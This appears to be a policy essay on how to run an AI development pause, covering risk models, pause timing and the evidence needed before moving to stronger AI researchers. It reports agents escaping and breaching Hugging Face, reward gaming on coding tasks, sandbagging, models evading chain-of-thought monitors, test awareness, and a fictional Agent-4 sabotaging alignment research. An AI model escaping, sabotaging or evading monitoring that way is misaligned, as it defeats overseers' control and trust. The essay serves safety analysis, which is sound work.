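If Agent-4 goes first, its six months carry a risk of 2.5%. Its 20 units then cut Agent-3's yearly risk from 1% to 0.64%, so the remaining six months add about 0.3%. The total is about 2.8%, because most of the danger came before the research that could have reduced it. The same reasoning holds for any number of models, as long as research lowers all their risks in the same proportion. The managers should leave the most dangerous research until last, when their safeguards are best.

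This assumes that safeguards developed with one model work on the next. If there is a 25% chance that they don't, Agent-3's research would lower Agent-4's risk by only 15% on average, and the total for starting with Agent-3 would rise to about 2.6%. That is still lower than the total for Agent-4. The managers could also test the safeguards on the stronger model before giving it much freedom, which would improve the odds.

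Starting with the weaker model has one real drawback. If the pause ended unexpectedly after six months, the managers would have 10 units of research instead of 20. Managers who doubt the pause will last may want to switch to the stronger model earlier. But they would then take the greater risk sooner, with weaker safeguards, and the pause might still last the full year.

### Good management or a longer pause

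Kwa would prefer one well-run year to three average ones, at least if a government imposed the pause late. He gives the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris as an example of a good manager. He expects good management to make safety research more than ten times as fast as bad management.

A manager who gets useful research done more than three times as fast as another will produce more in one year than the other does in three, so the comparison doesn't require a tenfold difference. Kwa expects the gain to come partly from choosing the right level of risk, partly from better interpreting unclear evidence about safety, and partly from advancing capabilities that don't make the AIs more dangerous.

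The option of using a stronger model is a weak argument for the shorter pause. A cautious manager with three years could use Agent-2 throughout and produce 30 units at a risk of 0.6%. A manager with one year would need the mix of Agent-3 and Agent-4 to produce as much, at a risk of 3%. Even a full year on Agent-4 would lower total risk more than three years on Agent-2 only if each unit reduced risk by more than 0.44 percentage points.

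The need to avoid a model that is too strong is a better argument. Suppose each unit lowers later risk by 0.1 percentage points. A reckless manager who runs Agent-4 for three years produces 120 units, which lower later risk by 12 points, but the pause itself carries a risk of about 15%, so the world ends up about 3 points worse off. If the manager is bad enough, extra time only does more harm. A good manager who runs Agent-3 for one year leaves the world 1 point better off.

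Safer ways to speed up the work help too. If good management doubled every model's speed without changing the risk, one year could only match the cautious manager's three years, with 30 units at 0.6% risk.

The difference would approach tenfold only if the managers also differed in how much of their research is useful. Suppose the average manager wastes two-thirds of the work on questions that turn out not to matter. Agent-2 then produces 3.3 useful units a year, or 10 over three years. Suppose the good manager wastes nothing, doubles the speed of both agents, and divides the year equally between Agent-2 and Agent-3. That year produces 30 useful units, nine times the average manager's yearly output. Both pauses carry a risk of 0.6%.

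I made up the factors in that example to see what Kwa's claim would require. A large difference in waste is plausible, since choosing the right questions is one of the hardest parts of safety research. A threefold advantage therefore seems quite possible, but a tenfold one would require several factors to be favorable at once.

Kwa also argues, correctly, that making a pause ten times longer would take an immense amount of diplomacy. But putting someone like Shlegeris in charge of a government-imposed pause would also take political effort, because the companies and governments involved would have to give up control to someone who might tell them to switch off their best models. Preparing plans and training managers in advance looks much easier than either.

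People disagree about whether AI companies should run the research. One critic argues that a company that had just stopped racing would still have a culture of scaling, staff attached to building very powerful systems, and deals ready that would make it rich if it resumed. Defenders reply that the companies' staff have the most expertise and several months' more experience with the most capable models. Both points seem right, which suggests using the companies' researchers but giving someone else the final say on which model to run.

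Time and good management make each other more valuable. An extra year under a manager who works nine times as fast produces nine times as much as it would otherwise. The extra year may also make it possible to use a weaker and safer model, which even an excellent manager can't do without time. Kwa accepts that a longer pause has some value because it gives the managers more time to understand the situation.

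### How Kwa could be wrong

Kwa lists several ways in which his view of management could be mistaken:

- The world may be able to pause early, before AIs pose a significant risk, at little cost.
- The world may have to pause early, because AIs become dangerous before they speed up research much. Kwa thinks current evidence mostly rules this out.
- Humans may have to do safety research themselves, even after AIs automate capability research, because its results are harder to verify.
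- Heads of AI labs may be good at managing safety research because their experience with capabilities carries over. Even then, Kwa would much prefer Shlegeris or OpenAI's Sam Altman to the US or Chinese government.
- Pausing indefinitely may be easy once everyone realises that AIs are about to become dangerous, a situation Kwa compares to nuclear weapons today.

Most of these possibilities would make the length of the pause more important. If a pause could start early or last indefinitely with few drawbacks, there would be no hurry, and the managers could use the weakest model that helped at all. If humans had to do most of the research, even excellent managers couldn't get ten years' worth of research done in one year.

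One commenter thinks AIs will probably become dangerous before they speed up research much. He points out that the fact that current AIs are harmless doesn't show whether an AI that could double the speed of the most important alignment research would be safe.

Kwa replies that AIs are getting better at research skills such as programming and mathematics faster than they are getting more misaligned or better at covert sabotage. He thinks they would be seriously dangerous by the time research doubles in speed only if misalignment and sabotage ability both jumped suddenly. He admits that tests for alignment are poor and that companies could soon build AIs that no longer reason in readable text. He would change his mind if AIs stopped improving at choosing research questions while their bad behaviour became more frequent or more extreme.

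The evidence from 2026 partly supports Kwa. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled suggests that AIs can speed up capability research a good deal without causing a catastrophe. But the commenter asked about the hardest alignment research, for which nobody has a comparable estimate. OpenAI's agents also escaped in July, which is the kind of extreme behaviour Kwa said would worry him. One incident can't show a trend, but it should make him less confident.

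### If alignment is too hard for any fixed pause

Another commenter rejects the whole comparison. He expects that if the world agreed to a pause of fixed length and started it when AI was powerful enough to "help" with alignment, everyone would die as soon as the pause ended. A three-year pause would then be three times as valuable as a one-year pause, but only because people would live longer, and how well the pause was managed would hardly matter.

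Kwa asked the commenter which of two things he believed. One was that alignment is so hard that three years of survival are worth more than the chance of solving it during the pause. The other was that AIs would sabotage the research without the managers noticing, even if the managers were extremely suspicious of any model that had shown the abilities needed for sabotage. The commenter answered that, for a fixed pause, survival is "absolutely" worth more. He gave the same answer, less confidently, without assuming a fixed length.

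In terms of the calculation, he thinks research barely lowers later risk. If that is right, the managers shouldn't even use Agent-2, since they would be taking a 0.2% risk each year for almost no benefit. But he would have to be very sure that research helps so little. Suppose there is a 90% chance that research is useless and a 10% chance that each unit lowers later risk by 1 percentage point. Each unit would then lower later risk by 0.1 percentage points on average, which on Kwa's figures is still enough to justify using Agent-3.

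That argument isn't quite fair to him, because someone so pessimistic about alignment would probably also think Agent-3 more dangerous than Kwa does. If Agent-3 carried a risk of 3% a year, each unit would have to be worth 0.28 points, and the pessimist might reasonably stick with Agent-2. His view is a stronger argument against a fixed end date than against using AI researchers.

At the other extreme, one commenter would rather have a single year with something close to superintelligence than a century of alignment research with capabilities frozen. The century looks better on Kwa's figures, because a hundred years of purely human research would produce 100 units, compared with 40 from a year with Agent-4, and would carry no risk from stronger AIs. A far more capable AI might produce much more than 40 units, but it would probably also be far more dangerous. However, nobody knows how to keep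 a pause going for a century.

### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation treats the risk of each model as known. In the discussion of *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, one participant points out that experts' estimates of the chance of doom range from 99% to 0.0001%. Another replies that the managers need to know only the chance that a particular model, used in a particular way, causes a particular catastrophe. People will already have trained and tested the model, so experts should disagree much less about this. That seems likely, but even modest uncertainty can change the answer.

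Suppose the managers' best guess is that Agent-3 carries a risk of 1% a year, but they see a 10% chance that the true figure is 20%. The average is then 2.9%, and moving up from Agent-2 is worthwhile only if a unit of research lowers later risk by 0.27 percentage points, rather than the 0.08 needed if the risk were 1%. Managers who ignore the unlikely bad cases will choose models that are too strong. Managers can also reduce the uncertainty by using some of the research to measure the risk.

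Failures may also be linked, because a model may be scheming from the start or not at all, and thousands of copies would share the same aims. A yearly rate doesn't capture this, since it implies that the danger builds up steadily. If a model meant to act as soon as it could, the first months would be the most dangerous. A model waiting for more power could get through a long pause without any visible trouble, and its good behaviour during that time would be misleading.

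The same flaw can undermine both the research and the safeguards. In the *AI 2027* story, Agent-4 deliberately underperforms on the small part of alignment research that it expects to solve the problem or expose its scheming. It does the rest properly, so most of its output looks fine. If a real model did this, its 40 units a year might be worth less than Agent-2's 10. Agent-3 is also in charge of testing Agent-4, but the tests are shorter and simpler than real work, so Agent-4 recognises them and behaves well. Moving from weaker to stronger models protects people only if the weaker model's tests can catch the stronger one misbehaving.

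Finally, some research can't be hurried, such as tests of how models behave on very long tasks. Human researchers may also need time to notice that a popular idea is wrong. If one essential result takes two years, a one-year pause will fail with any of Kwa's models, however well the research is managed.

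## When the pause should begin

If a pause can last only a year or so, its managers have to choose when to start it. They could pause now, while AI still mostly assists human researchers, or wait until it can do much more of the research. A later pause should produce more safety work in the same time, but only if people recognise the right moment and can still stop then.

### The case for waiting

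A developer six months ahead of its rivals can use that lead only once. If AI doubles the speed of safety research today, a six-month pause now produces as much research as a year without AI. If the developer waits until AI makes the research ten times faster, a pause of the same length produces as much as five years without AI.

A later pause would also let researchers study systems closer to the ones they fear. The AI Futures Project cares most about slowing down late, when going too fast is most dangerous and smarter AIs can help with both alignment and governance.

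An early pause also gives up the benefits of better AI while the danger is still fairly low. According to *Stop AI now*, which opposes waiting, many people in AI safety want to keep building partly for this reason. The essay treats the argument about safety research as more serious.

The idea of a limited budget of months applies to a company or country that pauses alone. If all the leading developers stopped together, nobody's lead would shrink, and pausing for a month now wouldn't have to shorten a later pause.

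### Bostrom's timing model

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), makes the most detailed case for a late pause. He takes a person-affecting view, counting only the interests of people who already exist. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might be able to cure disease and ageing. He therefore compares building one to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

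He uses his basic model to work out when to launch artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he doesn't distinguish sharply from superintelligence. Before the launch, people have a 2.5% chance of dying each year, which gives them 40 more years on average. If the launch succeeds, death rates fall to those of healthy 20-year-olds, and people can expect to live another 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies. Safety research lowers the chance of failure by a fixed proportion each year.

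Suppose an immediate launch has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. Launching now gives people an 80% chance of 1,400 more years, or 1,120 years on average.

Each year of waiting costs 2.5% of people their 80% chance of a very long life. That lowers the average person's chance of getting one by 2 percentage points a year. Safety research at first raises it by about 2.1 points a year, so waiting is just worthwhile. As the risk falls, there is less of it left to remove, and the benefit shrinks. The best delay is

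t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the initial risk (0.2), r is the continuous rate of safety progress (0.105, equivalent to 10% a year), m₀ is the death rate before launch (0.025) and m₁ is the death rate afterwards (1/1,400). The answer is 0.67 years, or about eight months, by which time the risk has fallen to 18.6%.

The best delay changes a great deal with the assumptions, as these results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show.

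| Yearly fall in risk | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense only when the initial risk is high and safety research progresses at a moderate pace. If research is very slow, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, and if it is very fast, a short delay is enough.

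### Why Bostrom would hurry and then pause

Bostrom expects safety progress to speed up once AGI exists, because researchers can then test the real system and get its help with their work. He expects this "safety windfall" to fade as they solve the easier problems.

In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away, and until then safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. After AGI arrives, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% for the next year, 10% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on.

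Suppose the initial risk is 50%. Five years of research reduce it to about 30% before AGI arrives. The first four months of the pause reduce it to about 21%, and the following year to 15%. In the model, the best time to launch is at that point, after a pause of 1.3 years. Risk falls about nine times as fast in the first months of the pause as it did just before AGI arrived.

Bostrom then lets the decision-maker choose how soon to build AGI as well. In the same scenario with an initial risk of 20%, the best strategy in the model is to build it immediately instead of in five years, and then pause for 1.3 years, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The most productive period for safety research then starts sooner, so fewer people die waiting.

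These more complex models assume life after AGI is twice as good, give less weight to later years, and include some risk aversion. The advice still depends on the windfall, which Bostrom assumes and doesn't measure. If AGI were no easier to make safe than earlier systems, there would be much less reason to hurry towards it.

The model also assumes that the main danger from AGI comes at launch, so a company that already has AGI can study it in relative safety. But OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026 while the company was testing them. Bostrom considers a world that becomes more dangerous once AGI exists, and finds that this favours shorter pauses. The added danger should also make people less willing to build AGI quickly, but his calculation of when AGI should arrive leaves that out.

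He does not treat the model as a policy recommendation, and he lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Development could move to the military or to less careful countries, and a short pause could become permanent. Warnings could also lose credibility if companies ignored them and no catastrophe followed.

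Only some of these problems are arguments for waiting. A late pause, like an early one, could push work into secret military projects, and the results might be worse because the AI would be more powerful. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its own lead. This avoids many of the problems because the pause ends when a rival catches up. He notes that such leads are now only a few months.

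### If future generations count

Bostrom's advice changes a lot if people who don't yet exist matter too. In the example where the risk of extinction starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting five years instead of eight months would cut that risk from 18.6% to 11.8%. It would also shorten existing people's average remaining life by about 2%, from about 1,121 years to 1,094. Anyone who gives much weight to future generations should prefer the longer wait.

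Suppose the goal is to maximize humanity's chance of survival, dangers other than AI carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and a successful superintelligence would remove those dangers. Waiting then improves the odds until the risk from AI falls below 1%, which takes about 29 years at the same rate of progress. If the other dangers add up to 1% a year, the best delay is about eight years. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* makes the more general point that delay tends to make humanity safer when the risk from AI is high relative to other risks.

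Safety research probably can't keep removing 10% of the remaining risk every year for three decades, so the 29-year figure is only an illustration. But other work also finds that humanity should accept less risk than its present members might. Binder's 2021 timing model, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, suggests that humanity as a whole could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, while selfish people who care about their own survival should accept more. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

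Concern for future generations is a reason to wait longer before launching superintelligence, but not necessarily to start a short pause earlier. If a country can pause for only a year, the pause may still achieve the most if it starts once more capable AI exists. That concern does weaken Bostrom's argument for reaching that stage quickly, because his main reason for rushing is that existing people die in the meantime.

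Häggström replies to Bostrom in *Full speed ahead!*. He objects to Bostrom leaving out future generations and doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for a chance to live to 1,000. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

Bostrom could answer that people dying of disease never consented to a delay either. He points out that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch. But Häggström is right that people may reasonably care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. A government can't rely on a model that leaves this out to decide how much risk to take on everyone's behalf.

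### The case for starting now

The AI researcher Katja Grace argues in *AI pause the case for ASAP* that people who want to wait are too confident that AI development can be stopped later. Stopping takes time, and AI would keep getting more dangerous while governments and companies tried to stop it. She thinks some models already seem somewhat dangerous, and nobody can tell how dangerous the newest ones are. Waiting until everyone is confident of the danger would mean starting the pause very late.

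One commenter replies that the US government could order the big AI companies to stop before it works out the details, and cites the government's controls on Anthropic's Fable model as evidence that it can act fast. That seems right for a crude domestic halt. An international pause would take much longer, and another commenter expects any agreement to set a start date two years away.

Grace believes that pausing now would make a later pause much more likely, whereas some advocates of waiting treat a pause as something that can be used up. She argues that many people don't support a pause because they think it is impossible, and that a first one would prove them wrong and set up the systems needed for another. She says the public already dislikes AI but feels powerless, and she expects people to become more active after seeing institutions control it.

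A commenter doubts this because many people became more critical of Covid restrictions after living through them. Another answers that a pause in AI research would hardly disturb most people's lives. The second commenter is probably right about a pause that leaves existing products available, though investors and AI companies would still have strong reasons to oppose a second one. A third commenter sees about a 50% chance that an early pause would make a later one more likely. Nobody has good evidence for a much more confident answer, partly because the effect would depend on how well the first pause went.

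Dickens (2026) adds in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* that commercial pressure will grow, because human-level AI would be worth so much money that companies would lobby hard to keep improving it. A company deciding whether to stop would weigh a certain loss of profit against an uncertain disaster, which makes it easy to believe that one more model will be safe.

He also warns that if a few people with a strong AI could do the work of a large research team, secret research would be harder to catch. He somewhat overstates this problem for frontier models, which still take huge clusters of chips to train. But better methods could reduce the number of chips needed.

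*Stop AI now* warns that company heads may be unable to stop development at the critical moment, for instance because a dangerous AI has already escaped. Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay a training run by at least six weeks shows that a leading developer can still hold back when its models are very valuable. But such a short delay is only weak evidence that it would pause for a year.

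Dickens acknowledges an important argument against his view. If AI takes many people's jobs, public anger could create enough support for a pause to overcome the commercial pressure. That could happen before AI becomes too dangerous to control, but a plan that depends on it would need the mass unemployment to come first.

### What should trigger a pause

People who want to delay the pause need to say what they are waiting for. Otherwise, companies can decide with each new model that the time hasn't come.

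*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that a pause begin when a model fails its developer's tests for dangerous capabilities. The developer would then pause some of its research and development and notify the other developers, who would pause similar work. They would all resume once they had analysed the danger and put adequate safeguards in place. The scheme could start as a voluntary arrangement and later become a contract or a law.

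A test of this kind ties the pause to something concrete, but someone has to build the dangerous system before it can fail. Passing may also reveal little about a system's risk. In one version of his model, Bostrom assumes that a system's chance of failing a safety test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe. A system with a 20% risk would pass four times out of five, and one with a 10% risk would pass nine times out of ten, so a single pass would do little to distinguish them. Tests for particular skills may be more reliable, which is a reason to base the trigger on what a system can do and set it well below the level of capability people fear.

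The AI Futures Project prefers a milestone it calls Automated Coder, the point at which a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI. The group is confident that aggressive pacing should begin at roughly this point. In August 2026, its members' median forecasts for reaching the milestone ranged from 2027 to 2030.

The AI Futures Project worries that AI could pass more dangerous milestones before everyone agrees that Automated Coder has arrived. In its example, development at full speed would take 18 months to get from Automated Coder to an AI that beats top human experts at almost every kind of thinking. If governments took six months to agree and act, a third of that time would be gone. An international pause that took two years to arrange would come too late unless negotiations began well before Automated Coder arrived.

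The alignment roadmap for *AI 2040*, the group's proposal for an international slowdown, suggests pausing later, at about the level of AI capability where handoff first becomes possible. The AIs available during that pause would be far better researchers, but the company would have to reach that level without losing control.

In the roadmap, the company's AIs are also aligned by then, but the trigger for the pause should be their capability, not their alignment. If a company built AIs that could automate all its research and then found that they weren't aligned, it would have even more reason to stop. How much the AIs may do during the pause should depend on evidence of their alignment.

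### How the AI Futures Project moved towards an early pause

In August 2026, members of the AI Futures Project disagreed about whether to begin aggressive pacing immediately. Some thought an immediate start would clearly do more good than harm on average, while others thought it would be neutral or only slightly good. They disagreed partly because they had different forecasts of when Automated Coder would arrive. Members who expected it soon saw less difference between starting immediately and waiting for it.

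The group also wasn't sure which period most needed extra time. Early pacing would mainly delay the arrival of Automated Coder and do less to slow progress afterwards, which is more helpful if the danger begins early than if most of it comes later. Early pacing could also reduce the American lead over China, although the group noted this was less clear if American companies used the time to protect their models from theft.

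However, members worried that a government that promised to wait for Automated Coder might change its mind. Starting early would set a precedent and teach institutions how to pace well. Even the members who saw little direct benefit in aggressive pacing therefore wanted a moderate trial immediately.

By December, the group's published position was much firmer. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible. The pause would buy time and show China that the United States was serious. American negotiators would then try very hard to reach agreement on an international slowdown. If China were determined to race anyway, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

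Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, even with AI helping on safety. A lead of about a year can't provide that much time, so saving it for the best moment matters less than getting an agreement. He reads Amodei as believing instead that slowing down at home could be enough.

The plan makes sense if Lifland is right about how long the research will take. Giving up part of the American lead to pause would probably persuade China more than a speech, and a pause of a few months would leave most of that lead intact. But if the talks dragged on and then failed, the United States would have less time left for a later pause, when AI systems would be better at research. That would be a serious loss if a year of work by those systems could have solved the main problems.

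### Beliefs that would change the answer

When to pause depends largely on how likely a later pause is and how much more useful it would be. Suppose a country can use a year of its lead to pause now, when AI doubles the speed of safety research, or later, when AI makes it ten times faster. The early pause would produce two years' worth of research and the late one ten. If the country could definitely pause now, waiting would produce more research on average as long as the later pause had more than a 20% chance of happening. If AI would make safety research only four times faster by then, the chance would have to be more than 50%.

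The average makes waiting look a little too good, because averaging counts a small chance of a very productive pause as a fair substitute for a certain one. If the first two years of research would remove much of the danger, two certain years could be better than a one-in-three chance of ten. This matters most to someone who thinks today's models are similar enough to future ones for the research to carry over, while anyone who expects an entirely different kind of AI has more reason to wait.

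A reader who trusts capability tests and expects slow progress can also accept a later start, since there would be time to notice the danger and act. Sudden jumps in ability, or models that hide what they can do, would favour an earlier start. So would evidence that AI speeds up capability research much more than safety research, because the problem would then grow faster than the means of solving it during any delay.

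Beliefs about how China would respond can support either an early or a later pause. If an American pause would bring China into an agreement, it makes sense to start soon, while the United States can use its lead to bargain. If China would simply catch up, an early pause would use up time that the United States may need later. A short, public pause would provide some evidence of how China would respond, but it would shorten the American lead by perhaps two or three months.

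## What evidence allows a move to more capable AI

Once a pause has begun, every move to a stronger AI researcher should go through the same cycle:

1. The managers run a model under close monitoring, with limited access to the outside world.
2. The model does safety research.
3. People and other AIs test its findings.
4. Engineers use the findings that hold up to improve the safeguards.
5. The managers test a stronger model under the improved safeguards and decide whether it may take over some of the research.
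6. If warning signs appear, they return to the weaker model and look for the cause.

If the stronger AI turns out to be misaligned, people have to switch back to the weaker model and recheck everything the stronger one produced, including any monitoring method it helped to design. They can do this only if they kept a record of which model did what.

### Anthropic's bumpers

Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* describes a version of this cycle for a single model. The company trains a model to be helpful and honest, and audits it several times along the way. If an audit finds signs of misalignment, researchers look for the cause, such as badly labelled data or a task that rewards cheating. They then undo as much of the later training as necessary, change it and try again. They keep monitoring the model once it is in use, and look for a cause again if they see a serious warning sign.

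Anthropic had already done this on a small scale. When it tested partly trained versions of Claude 3.7, it found that the model was gaming its coding tasks to get higher scores, and it partly fixed the problem by changing the training. OpenAI did something similar in 2026 with a model built for very long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff who used the model internally saw failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring based on those failures, and then restored limited access.

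The bumpers plan assumes that nobody will understand alignment well enough in time to predict whether a training method works. It relies instead on two other assumptions, that repeated testing and retraining will produce a model with no warning signs after a fairly small number of attempts, and that such a model is very likely to be aligned. The second is shakier, because every time researchers retrain a model because it failed a test, they make it a little more likely that the next one passes for the wrong reason. The essay guesses that a company with many excellent tests might repeat the cycle thousands of times without making them unreliable, while a company with two or three could have this problem after a handful of attempts.

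According to the essay, the approach will probably start failing once AIs are much better than people at reasoning, because they might get around the tests in ways no human had thought of. The bumpers could therefore help people move from today's models to AIs of roughly human ability, but would offer much less protection with anything like the strongest model in Kwa's example. If attempts keep failing in the same way, the plan is to stop and explain why alignment looks so hard. That result would be strong evidence for extending the pause.

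### What monitoring has to cover

Monitoring has to cover the AI's actions, the reasoning it writes down and the research it produces. OpenAI's monitoring system, expanded in August 2026, concentrates on the first two. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), simple classifiers check the model's internal activity at every step as it writes. They pass anything worrying to AI investigators, which examine the model's actions, its reasoning and the full sequence of events.

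OpenAI sends likely breaches of critical security limits to its safety, security and research teams. It expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This is a good rule because work stops by default when people are unsure. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers, which should be manageable during a pause that frees up chips. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* adds that OpenAI can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

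OpenAI tested the system by replaying the records of July's attack on Hugging Face. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is fairly weak evidence, because OpenAI built the safeguards knowing what had happened. A new breach in September was a better test. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

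However, outsiders have found gaps in companies' internal monitoring. METR reports that in two exercises in 2026, its staff spent three weeks attacking the monitoring at Anthropic and then, with a colleague from the nonprofit Redwood Research, at OpenAI, and found new vulnerabilities both times. If one or two people can do this in three weeks, thousands of copies of a capable model could probably find more. METR also warns that AIs are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, so companies should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as their most critical security systems.

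The third part, checking the research itself, needs different methods. OpenAI's AI investigators look for things like data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to get around safeguards. An AI that quietly ran a misleading safety experiment would do none of these. The managers could have a different model repeat important experiments, and insert known errors into some reports to measure how often reviewers catch them. People should check the results that support moving to a stronger model.

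### Reasoning that is harder to read

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this "chain of thought" can reveal a plan to cheat before the model carries it out. Gizmodo notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper that described reading these chains as a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company as describing a "substantial decrease". According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without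 being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's monitors on sabotage tasks.

OpenAI points out that these findings come mostly from tests in which people instructed the model to evade monitoring. It also says Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

Astra may well behave better, but the two findings aren't independent. If the flags relied partly on written reasoning, some of the drop could mean only that the monitors saw less. Tests based only on a model's actions, such as whether it opened a file it was told to leave alone, avoid this problem.

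The reasoning of future models could be much harder to read. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more of its reasoning without producing text. Experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and extending it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

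A pause would be a good time to agree to keep models' reasoning readable. Without an agreement, a company that did this could fall behind one that didn't. The managers of a pause could also choose a slightly weaker research model because they can read its reasoning.

### What a passed test is worth

Even a good test leaves some doubt. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new model has a 20% chance of being misaligned, and that a test flags 70% of misaligned models and 5% of aligned ones. If the test doesn't flag the model, there is still about a 7% chance that it is misaligned.

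Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would be misaligned and 60 of those would pass. Of the 800 aligned models, 760 would pass. A model that passes therefore has a 60 in 820 chance of being misaligned, or 7.3%. If the models that passed then took a second test of the same quality with independent errors, 18 misaligned models and 722 aligned ones would pass, reducing the chance to 2.4%.

| Test results | Chance that the model is misaligned |
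|---|---|
| No test yet | 20% |
| One pass | 7.3% |
| Two passes on independent tests | 2.4% |
| Two passes on tests with the same blind spot | 7.3% |
| One pass and one fail on independent tests | 52.5% |
| One fail | 77.8% |

If ten safety tests all miss exactly the same unsafe models, passing all ten gives no more evidence that a model is safe than passing one.

The difference can determine whether a stronger model is acceptable. Suppose a misaligned model would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year, even under monitoring. The remaining risk would be about 1.5% a year after one pass, which is more than Kwa's guess of 1% for Agent-3, and about 0.5% after two independent passes.

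People who start with different beliefs may still disagree after seeing the same test results. Someone who thought the model had a 50% chance of being misaligned would put it at 24% after the model passed once and 9% after it passed twice. More passes on the same tests wouldn't resolve the disagreement, but a new kind of test might.

The example can also show how retraining makes a test less reliable. The first test flags 180 of the 1,000 models, 140 of them misaligned. Suppose the company retrains all 180 until they pass. If retraining fixes 70 of the 140 misaligned models and only teaches the other 70 to pass, those 70 join the 60 misaligned models that the test missed, so 130 of the 1,000 passing models are misaligned. A model that passes now has a 13% chance of being misaligned, up from 7.3% before retraining, so it makes sense to hold back some tests and never train against them.

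Truly independent tests are hard to find. One approach is to combine different kinds of evidence, such as a model's behaviour and its internal activity, and another is to use tests from different organisations. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. But tests from different companies can share the same weaknesses. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a report by the UK's AI Security Institute which found that many tests for scheming relied on anecdotes and had no control conditions. Some had been set up to push models towards misbehaving. Such tests can show that a model is capable of alarming behaviour, but they show much less about how likely that behaviour is in normal use.

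### Models that know they are being tested

Every figure in the example is valid only if a misaligned model behaves the same when it is being tested. This was already doubtful by 2025. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that Anthropic's model openly showed signs of recognising a test about 13% of the time, and generally behaved unusually well afterwards.

Anthropic's researchers found and suppressed internal signs that the model recognised a test. In some cases the model then misbehaved more often, although it was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models. Anthropic suspected that recognising a test reminded the model of its ethical principles. That explanation is much less sinister than deliberate deception, but either way the tests made the model look safer than it was.

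If this kind of awareness cut the share of misaligned models that the test catches from 70% to 20%, passing the test once would lower the chance that a model is misaligned only from 20% to 17.4%. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes OpenAI's proposal that developers track how often a model recognises that it is being tested and stop work if that rate exceeds a set limit.

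A model may also hide its abilities, or sandbag, which could lead the managers to give it safeguards meant for a weaker model. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) listed sandbagging as an area that needed better tests, and Astra's results suggest that it still does. The managers can compare a model's test scores with its everyday work, because a model that is useful as a researcher can't easily hide all its skills in that work. But this comparison works less well for skills that its normal work doesn't require, such as sabotage.

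The bumpers essay also suggests asking researchers to build a deliberately misaligned model that passes all the tests. If they succeed, the tests aren't good enough. If they fail, that is only mildly reassuring, since a model could be misaligned in many ways they didn't try.

### Safety cases before the next step

One way to turn this evidence into a decision is to require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The people who want to go ahead then have the burden of proof.

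On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning that treat safety cases as an "aspirational north star". The company admitted these safety cases would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings surprises. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, TheZvi wasn't sure the plan would be enough but thought fully carrying it out would be a huge improvement.

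By November, OpenAI had begun using safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

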